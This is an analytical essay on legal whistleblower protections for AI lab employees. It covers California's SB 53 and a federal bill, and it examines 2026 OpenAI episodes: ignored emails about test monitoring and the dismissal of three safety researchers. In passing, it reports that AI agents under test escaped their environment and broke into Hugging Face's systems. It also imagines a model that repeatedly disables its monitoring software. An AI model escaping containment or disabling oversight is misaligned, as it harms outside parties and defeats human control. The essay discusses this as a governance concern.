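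Someone at OpenAI also has to decide whether a report qualifies. If Compliance concludes a danger is too vague or too small, it may not pass the report on, and directors wouldn't know it existed. The law doesn't require directors to act on the reports they do receive. But it makes it harder for them to say later that nobody told them, which probably gives a careful director a fairly strong incentive to act.

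The penalties for breaking the whistleblower rules are weak. LawAI puts the maximum government fine at $10,000 per violation, less than 0.002 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The law's fines of up to $1 million apply only to other failures, such as not following a published safety framework. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. If she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, a court must issue an appropriate temporary order, and the company can't suspend that order by appealing. The order could conceivably keep her in her job while the case continues.

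An employee may use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she is sincere but has little evidence, and the company works out who she is and retaliates, she may have no claim even though she used the process as intended. LawAI also notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the people who report.

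### Three invented concerns

#### Weak protection against theft

A security engineer might discover that dozens of contractors could copy the weights of OpenAI's strongest model without anyone noticing. She would probably be a covered employee, since her job includes preventing incidents such as the theft of weights. The law also expressly covers risks from how a developer stores a model.

She would still need to connect the theft to one of the listed catastrophes. She would have a decent argument if OpenAI's tests showed that the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, but not if she feared only that a competitor would copy the model. She would also struggle if she expected criminals to use it for hacking, because the law counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

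It would be simpler for her to check what OpenAI has promised in its published framework, which must describe how the company protects unreleased weights. If the framework describes a control that the company isn't using, she can report a violation without predicting what a thief would do. Aschenbrenner's general argument in 2023 that security was inadequate would have been harder to fit into either category, even if SB 53 had existed then.

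#### A broken safety promise

Another engineer learns that OpenAI released a model without running a biological test that its framework required. This case is the easiest because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, so skipping the test is illegal. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the breach to a manager or a government agency, whether or not she is a covered employee.

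If OpenAI then published a report claiming the test had taken place, that would probably be a second violation, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. Jacob Hilton had complained that outsiders couldn't check such commitments, but employees can now report a broken one to the Attorney General if the company put it in the framework. A promise an executive made only in an interview would not be binding in the same way.

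#### Disagreement with the pace of development

A researcher might believe that OpenAI is building more powerful models faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that this could end in catastrophe. If he can't point to a broken rule or a particular model, he would probably have no protection under California law. The law lists loss of control as a catastrophic risk, but the danger he describes is hard to call "specific", and reasonable experts disagree about it. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar concern as his reason for leaving OpenAI.

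His legal position would be stronger if he had evidence about a particular system. For example, if tests showed that a model repeatedly disabled the software monitoring it, and his managers planned to give it access to critical computer networks anyway, he could describe a specific danger and how it might come about. Without such evidence, he can still raise an AI Safety Concern under OpenAI's policy, but he would be relying on the company's promise rather than on legal protection.

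### Employees in the European Union

OpenAI is also subject to the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, according to AIWI. The EU rules protect some public disclosures and also cover a whistleblower's relatives. SB 53's own provisions do not cover relatives, as LawAI notes, but section 1102.5 protects the family of someone who reports a legal violation. Covering relatives matters because couples often both work in AI. The EU rules do not protect an employee whose contract is under California law.

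### The federal whistleblower bill

A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
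|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | A bill |
| Who can report a danger | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Dangers covered | Those resulting from a listed catastrophic risk, above the thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
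| Violations covered | SB 53's transparency rules. Section 1102.5 covers other laws | Federal laws, where the violation relates to AI |
| Outside recipients | California Attorney General or a federal authority | The US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Regular reports to directors | Required of large developers | Not required |
| What the employee can win | Court orders and lawyers' fees, besides remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation |

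The bill would especially help the security engineer, because the opening line of the U.S. Senate text mentions "AI security vulnerabilities" separately from violations, so she might not need to link a possible theft to a weapon. It would do less for the engineer with the missing test, because breaking SB 53 violates state law rather than federal law.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify a serious flaw. An employee who reports a danger would also have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it, a phrase the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could hold one meeting about a concern and argue that it had responded. The employee would then have to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. Removing the phrase would be easy, and comparable federal whistleblower laws all seem to work without it.

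The bill also leaves out many outside testers, who may work for an evaluation organization with no paid contract with the AI company. Sayidali and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether a court would treat taking back an employee's equity as retaliation, which is an important question at OpenAI.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). As of October 2026, Congress had not enacted the protections, and the final law may not include them.

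### Federal attempts to override SB 53

By its own terms, California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, so a change in federal law could weaken it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws. According to San Francisco Public Press, the order also threatened to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that don't comply. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so a new federal law passed by Congress is the more direct threat.

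In late 2025, members of Congress considered using the defense bill to preempt state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that this would remove critical protections for whistleblowers, and more than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan had questioned OpenAI about its hotline in 2024.

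The draft would also require audits of leading AI companies twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but if it suspended SB 53 without an equivalent rule about directors, OpenAI would again be free to decide which warnings its board saw. Section 1102.5 might survive as a general employment law, but it would be less useful because breaking a published safety framework might no longer be illegal.

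In September 2026, Senate negotiators were still debating whether to make AI companies show that they take reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). As of October, no federal statute had displaced SB 53.

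### The arguments over these laws

Senator Coons, a supporter of whistleblower laws, said in a 2025 statement from his office that he had long worried that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators do. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee in charge of the federal bill to support it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress strengthened whistleblower protection in finance only after the Enron scandal and the 2008 crisis, and should not wait for a similar disaster in AI.

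Companies worry that whistleblower protections will expose trade secrets or be misused. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a sponsor of SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify for protection, more of them may use it unfairly against their employers. That concern is reasonable for public disclosure, which SB 53 doesn't protect. A report that goes only to a company's own directors reveals nothing to competitors. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing them to other officials.

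The legislature had already made large concessions on SB 53. Late changes included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further.

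Many advocates of whistleblower protection thought the law was too narrow. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough to report. This exaggerates slightly, because the employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief. Still, few people can estimate whether a new technology might injure 40 people or 60, and a frightened employee may stay silent rather than test her belief in court. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also criticized the law but credited it with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

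LawAI sees one advantage in limiting protection to safety staff, whose reports are likely to be better informed. But contractors often do safety testing too, and an employee outside the safety team may be the first to notice a skipped test. Mistaken reports do little harm inside a company, so protection for internal reports probably doesn't need to be as narrow as protection for reports to the government.

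Opponents of state laws also argue that companies can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of AI rules. This is a good argument for a single national standard on testing models, but a weaker one against whistleblower protection. A company that already runs a hotline in several countries can share the hotline's reports with directors every quarter without changing how it builds a model.

The Trump administration has favored voluntary commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that Trump called "morally binding", according to Koch and his co-authors. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, which could give directors another source of information. But because the commitments are only moral, an employee who loses her job can't sue over them.

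## Telling whether a warning was ignored or its author punished

A reporting channel can fail because nobody acts on a report, or because the person who made it suffers for it. Either failure is easy to allege but hard to prove, because an executive who turns down a warning may have considered it carefully, and an employee who reports a danger may also have broken an unrelated rule. Two episodes at OpenAI in 2026 raise these problems. In one, two employees emailed executives about the monitoring of models during testing. In the other, three safety researchers who had worked on some of the same issues lost their jobs.

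### When a warning counts as ignored

No company can act on every warning, so a lack of change doesn't by itself show that a warning was ignored. It is fairer to check whether someone with the power to act received the warning, considered it, and gave reasons that answered it. Considering a warning means doing something with it, such as asking a question, looking at the evidence or consulting someone who knows the subject.

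When an engineer warns that her team cut a safety test short, her department head might reply that the team dropped 40 questions because they duplicated others, and attach the comparison. She may still disagree, but he has considered her warning. If he replies only that the model has to ship on Friday, his reason is probably honest, but he could have given it whether or not the missing questions mattered.

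Later events are poor evidence of whether executives ignored a warning, because they may have weighed the risk sensibly and been unlucky, or never read the email and been lucky. What they wrote at the time is much better evidence, though outsiders rarely see it.

### The emails about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that they didn't think OpenAI was appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered by citing the release schedule. The New York Times later viewed the employees' emails.

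The warning reached people who could have ordered more monitoring or moved the release date. They gave the release date as their reason, but that has no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough, and there is no public sign that they considered that question. "Overruled" might be more exact than "ignored", but on the available evidence the warning fails the test.

That evidence is incomplete. The executives may have asked the security team about the monitoring in messages that the reporters didn't see. According to a summary published with the Times report, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report. The summary also says that OpenAI initially dismissed several security flaws that independent researchers had found at the company, which makes the employees' experience look less isolated.

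The exchange might not have counted as a failure under OpenAI's own rules. Top executives had the emails and are arguably the right people to make such a decision. Under the 2026 policy, Compliance could therefore have closed the matter without asking whether speed was worth the risk, a question that seems better suited to directors.

It is not publicly known whether any director heard about the emails. SB 53 requires directors to be informed each quarter about reports made through the law's anonymous process, but this requirement probably wouldn't cover an ordinary email to an executive. The executives could have forwarded the warning to directors anyway.

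The SSC had good reason to want it. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Сизов also reported on September 11 that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his views.

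If the committee never saw the emails, executives kept a relevant warning to themselves, whatever their motives. If the committee saw them and let the testing continue, any failure lay with the directors.

### When a dismissal counts as punishment

Retaliation is harm done to an employee because they raised a concern. The cause is hard to prove, since companies often have several reasons for firing someone. If an employee had to prove that their report was the only reason, the company could usually defeat the claim by finding another, such as a late project.

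California uses an easier standard, the contributing-factor test, in SB 53 and in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which applies to lawsuits under the state's general whistleblower law. The employee has to show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer then has to prove that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

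The employer must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", which in California means showing it is highly probable. In Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that employees suing under the general law don't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false. An employer can therefore retaliate illegally even against an employee who did break company rules.

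Suppose the engineer reports a missing test in March, and in April sends an unreleased test result to her personal email account. OpenAI fires her in May for sending it. If her manager's notes complain about "the hotline business", she can probably show that her report contributed to the firing. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have fired her for the email alone. Records showing that it had fired three other people for the same thing would help. If it had only warned those three, it would struggle to prove that, even though she broke the rule.

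Few managers write such notes, so employees usually depend on indirect evidence, most commonly timing. A dismissal a week after a report suggests a connection more strongly than one two years later. But the employer may have started investigating the employee before the report, and an employee who expects to be disciplined may make a report in the hope of protection.

Changing the explanation for a firing is also suspicious, because a company that fires someone for a real reason normally knows what it is. If the company cites a leak in October and poor performance in January, a court may suspect that it made up at least one of those reasons. Adding details to the original explanation is different, and companies often have to do it once a case begins.

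Unequal treatment is usually more persuasive evidence of retaliation. If five people sent the same document to an outside evaluator and OpenAI fired only the one who had complained about safety, sending the document doesn't explain why she was fired and the others weren't. But the company holds the records about the other four, which makes the unequal treatment harder for her to prove.

### OpenAI's reasons for dismissing three researchers

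Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Wang had co-led OpenAI's program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

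OpenAI publicly attributed the departures of three researchers to their handling of information rather than to safety. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. Its statement to The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, referred to policies on both "accessing and handling" information, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026).

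The company told Fortune that it had found a number of violations. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in. After the researchers published their side, OpenAI said on X that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

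As in Aschenbrenner's case, OpenAI has secrets to protect, and staff who work with outsiders see a lot of sensitive material. A researcher who is sincere about safety can still mishandle a document. Publishing the details of an investigation could also reveal the information OpenAI was trying to protect, or expose the company to a legal claim from the people it accused.

### What the researchers say happened

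Each of the three describes a different conversation with OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. In a post quoted by Forlini, he responded, "Talking to METR was my job." He also says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

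That establishes that he was allowed to talk to METR, but not that he was allowed to share everything he did. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood. This contradicts the company's claim that the policies were clear. Copies of the rules from July and August, along with Korbak's messages to METR, would probably show who is right.

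According to Koch and his co-authors, Balesni says he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read that text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. New designs could make the reasoning harder to read, and a company may be reluctant to give them up unless its competitors do too.

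The letter says that Balesni did this work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the company's top executives) and understood that senior people supported it. He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He later wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Balesni's contact with directors is unusual among the cases at OpenAI because, on his account, executives knew about it. The directors involved may be able to say whether he stayed within his instructions, though the letter doesn't name them and none appears to have spoken publicly. Even their support wouldn't settle the matter, because a director could have approved of the project without seeing the documents he sent to other organizations. His work presumably involved people at rival companies, so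 a detail he thought harmless might have been useful to them.

Wang's case doesn't seem to involve sharing. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. Her inbox combined the two accounts without showing which one a message belonged to. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

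If Wang's account is complete, dismissal seems harsh for a mistake she reported herself, and it could discourage others from reporting theirs. OpenAI would have a better case if there were other messages, or if the recruiting access had ended earlier than she says. Email systems usually log such things, so her account is probably the easiest of the three to check, but only for someone inside the company.

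The researchers also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on September 1 about security concerns over a technique used in OpenAI's Astra model. They say they don't know who did. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. That is a decent argument that they had no motive to leak, but it doesn't rule them out. They also deny telling the media about their dismissals.

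### The letter to the SSC and two other groups

The three published the letter on October 8 and addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter treats the Mission Advisory Council as one of the bodies responsible for overseeing safety but doesn't identify its members or powers, and no public description of it appears to be available. Its name suggests an advisory role, which would leave the SSC as the only recipient with the clear authority of a board committee.

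Besides defending themselves, the researchers made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
3. It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out how they may work with outside safety organizations.

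They asked OpenAI to share the letter widely among its staff. Publishing it also put pressure on everyone who received it, because a member of the Safety and Security Committee would find it hard to say later that the warning had not arrived.

Judged by the same test as the emails, the recommendations had reached people with power to act, but there is no public evidence of how the SSC considered them. The company, rather than the committee, replied the next day and mainly defended the dismissals. Huo reported that OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitment. No director appears to have replied publicly, though directors could have answered privately.

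In the letter, the researchers mention rumors about "a shared board-level memo" and say that OpenAI never raised the subject with them, so they had no chance to respond to what they believe is a mistaken assumption. They don't explain what the memo contained or who supposedly shared it.

The phrase could describe a memo that an employee sent to directors, or a confidential board document that somebody passed to an outsider. Punishing an employee for sending a memo would resemble the warning that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received for his security memo, while punishing somebody for passing on a confidential document would be ordinary discipline for a leak. This rumor is not enough to count the October dismissals as punishment for writing to the board, but directors would do well to find out what it was based on.

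### Evaluators, directors and leaks

Sharing information with evaluators, telling directors and leaking involve different permissions and risks, but much of the argument over the dismissals treats them as roughly the same.

| Act | Does the information leave the company? | When it is allowed | Protection under California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information to an outside evaluator | Yes, to an organization with a limited task | When the company has authorized that information for that task | Generally none for the disclosure itself |
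| Telling a director | No | Normally, since the board oversees the company, though managers may object to the route | Possible, if the employee reports a legal violation or a danger that SB 53 covers |
| Leaking | Yes, to someone the company has not authorized | Not under the company's rules | Generally none, unless the recipient is a government agency and the report qualifies |

An employee with permission to share some information may share more than the permission covers. Suppose OpenAI lets METR read the records of one break-in, and an employee adds a diagram of how the company trains its next model. METR is a trusted evaluator, but the diagram has nothing to do with its task. The employee might reply that METR couldn't understand the records without it. Whether this is a breach depends on what the agreement covers and whom the employee asked before sending the diagram.

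Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They note that on September 12 Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. The contrast is a fair criticism of the company's priorities, but it is slightly too simple, because a company can give evaluators access and still decide what they see, and Altman's remark didn't authorize sharing any particular document.

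Still, the company's position would be easier to defend if it had given investigators more access. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, in for only six days after the break-in, Nolan writes, and critics complained about how little time and access METR got. A conscientious contact person would have felt pressure both from METR, which needed information to do a credible investigation, and from his employer, which wanted to limit what METR learned. That could plausibly have led to a dispute over what Korbak was allowed to share, though neither he nor OpenAI has described one in detail.

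### Were the three punished for raising concerns?

The legal question is probably easier to answer than the factual one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who give information to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organizations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan, who quotes him, also concluded that the researchers were unlikely to qualify for protection. Bullock added that OpenAI might still have been wrong to fire them, but he took no position on whether it was.

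Balesni's discussions with directors could in principle have protected him because they were internal, but he describes working with them on a policy, not reporting a violation or a specific danger. Wang has not publicly identified a report that she thinks led to her dismissal. Without a protected report, the contributing-factor test does not apply, however unfair the dismissal was.

The timing doesn't help much in determining whether their safety work contributed to the dismissals. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the break-in, and OpenAI dismissed the three about a month later. The company may have been annoyed by an embarrassing investigation, but the timing fits equally well if it found a leak on September 1, spent four weeks investigating and then acted on what it discovered. OpenAI has not said publicly when its own investigation began or what prompted it.

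OpenAI's public reason has concerned sensitive information from the start, but it may be inconsistent with what the researchers say they heard privately. If someone told Balesni that he spoke too much to safety organizations, the objection sounds broader than mishandling a document. But "too much" could have meant that he spoke too often or that he revealed too much, and the difference is important. OpenAI could narrow the dispute by saying whether it accepts the researchers' accounts of those conversations.

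Evidence about whether OpenAI treated Balesni differently from other employees might be most useful, but almost none is public. It would help to know whether others sent METR similar material and kept their jobs, what usually happens to someone who opens an executive's message by mistake, and how OpenAI treated the managers Balesni consulted. His dismissal would look more like punishment for his views if those managers approved exactly what he sent and faced no consequences, but not if he showed them one version and sent another.

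All three researchers accused of misconduct worked on safety, and before joining OpenAI they had started a position paper together on monitoring AI reasoning. Huo reports their claim that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time on separate grounds, which is a reason to take the claim seriously. But people who work closely together may also share information in the same way, so one investigation could easily have led from one of them to the others.

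If Korbak and Balesni have accurately reported what they heard, the dismissals look more connected with the researchers' outside safety work than OpenAI's public statements suggest. The violations OpenAI alleged could still be real. Only the contents of the messages would show whether the company was protecting secrets or disciplining people for being too open with evaluators.

### What outsiders still can't see

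OpenAI hasn't published the information it says the three mishandled, the policies they allegedly broke or the findings of its investigation. Nolan notes that the company also hasn't named the outside organization involved. She cites a Bloomberg report that some of the material concerned "the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure", which could range from a sensitive security design to a general description of its computers.

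Dismissals for leaking information are harder to judge than most, because the company can't describe a secret very well without giving some of it away. Instead, it asks people to accept its word that the secret mattered. The employee may be convinced that the document was harmless, but publishing it to prove her point could breach her confidentiality agreement.

Unwritten habits also make it harder to tell why a company disciplined someone. Employees may have shared drafts with evaluators for years even though a written policy forbade it. The company can then enforce the policy against one person without inventing a new rule, and that person can truthfully say that everyone did it. Aschenbrenner's dispute over his planning document involved the same problem, which will persist until companies write down what their staff may share.

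Independent directors can judge the dismissals much better than the public can, because they can read the messages without making them public, compare them with the rules in force at the time and ask how the company treated other people. Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC a month before the letter, had written that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He was writing about AI developers' conduct in general, but the standard suits this case well. The directors could commission an outside lawyer to examine the file and publish a conclusion that leaves out the secrets. Even a brief statement that they had reviewed the file, and whether they agreed with the dismissals, would be more informative than anything OpenAI has said.

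Government investigators could obtain some of the records too. Nolan reports that California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither investigation was about the dismissals, but the emails warning about poor monitoring seem highly relevant to both. Congressman Greg Casar called the dismissals outrageous and said he would send OpenAI a "demand for transparency". As of December 2026, no lawsuit or official inquiry over the dismissals appears to be public.

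### The argument about a chilling effect

The researchers' broader complaint is that the dismissals will have a chilling effect, meaning that employees who have done nothing wrong will keep quiet because they fear the same treatment. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed.

Uncertainty about which disclosures are allowed is important to this argument. An employee who knows that she may send an evaluator test results but not training methods can send the results without worrying. If she knows only that OpenAI fired three colleagues after some kind of contact with outsiders, she may send nothing, which prevents useful discussions as well as harmful leaks. She may also hesitate to write to a director, although that is a completely different act, because she isn't sure what got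 her colleagues fired.

Dismissals can make other employees afraid to raise concerns even if every dismissal was justified, because colleagues don't know what is in the investigation file. OpenAI's statement that the dismissals weren't about speaking out is useful, as is its policy against retaliation, but a frightened employee can't check whether the statement is true or the policy was followed.

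The best objection is that discipline is meant to deter people to some extent. OpenAI wants its staff to hesitate before sending confidential material to outsiders, and a company that never fired anyone for a serious leak would soon have trouble keeping secrets. Joshua Achiam's prediction about the Right to Warn letter, that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings, also applies here.

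There is also little evidence so far that the dismissals have discouraged staff from raising concerns. It comes mainly from the dismissed researchers, who say their former colleagues are afraid, and they can hardly be neutral. Forlini describes continuing discussion and controversy inside the company after the dismissals. But arguing about colleagues' jobs is safer than reporting one's own manager, so this doesn't show that people would still use the hotline.

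OpenAI could check whether reports to the hotline and questions to the SSC fell after October, but it would need to interpret the numbers carefully, because a drop might mean fewer problems and a rise might mean that people had become more worried. An outside firm could also survey employees anonymously on whether they would report a concern about a senior executive, and send the results straight to independent directors. That seems a better way to settle the argument than exchanging assurances on social media.

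The researchers' most concrete fear was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and on November 16 it announced a pilot program of embedded assessments with METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for talking with employees, settling disputes and deciding what assessors may publish. Clear rules of this kind are much of what the letter asked for, and they could make it safer for employees to speak frankly to evaluators. They came too late to help anyone judge what Korbak and Balesni had done over the summer.
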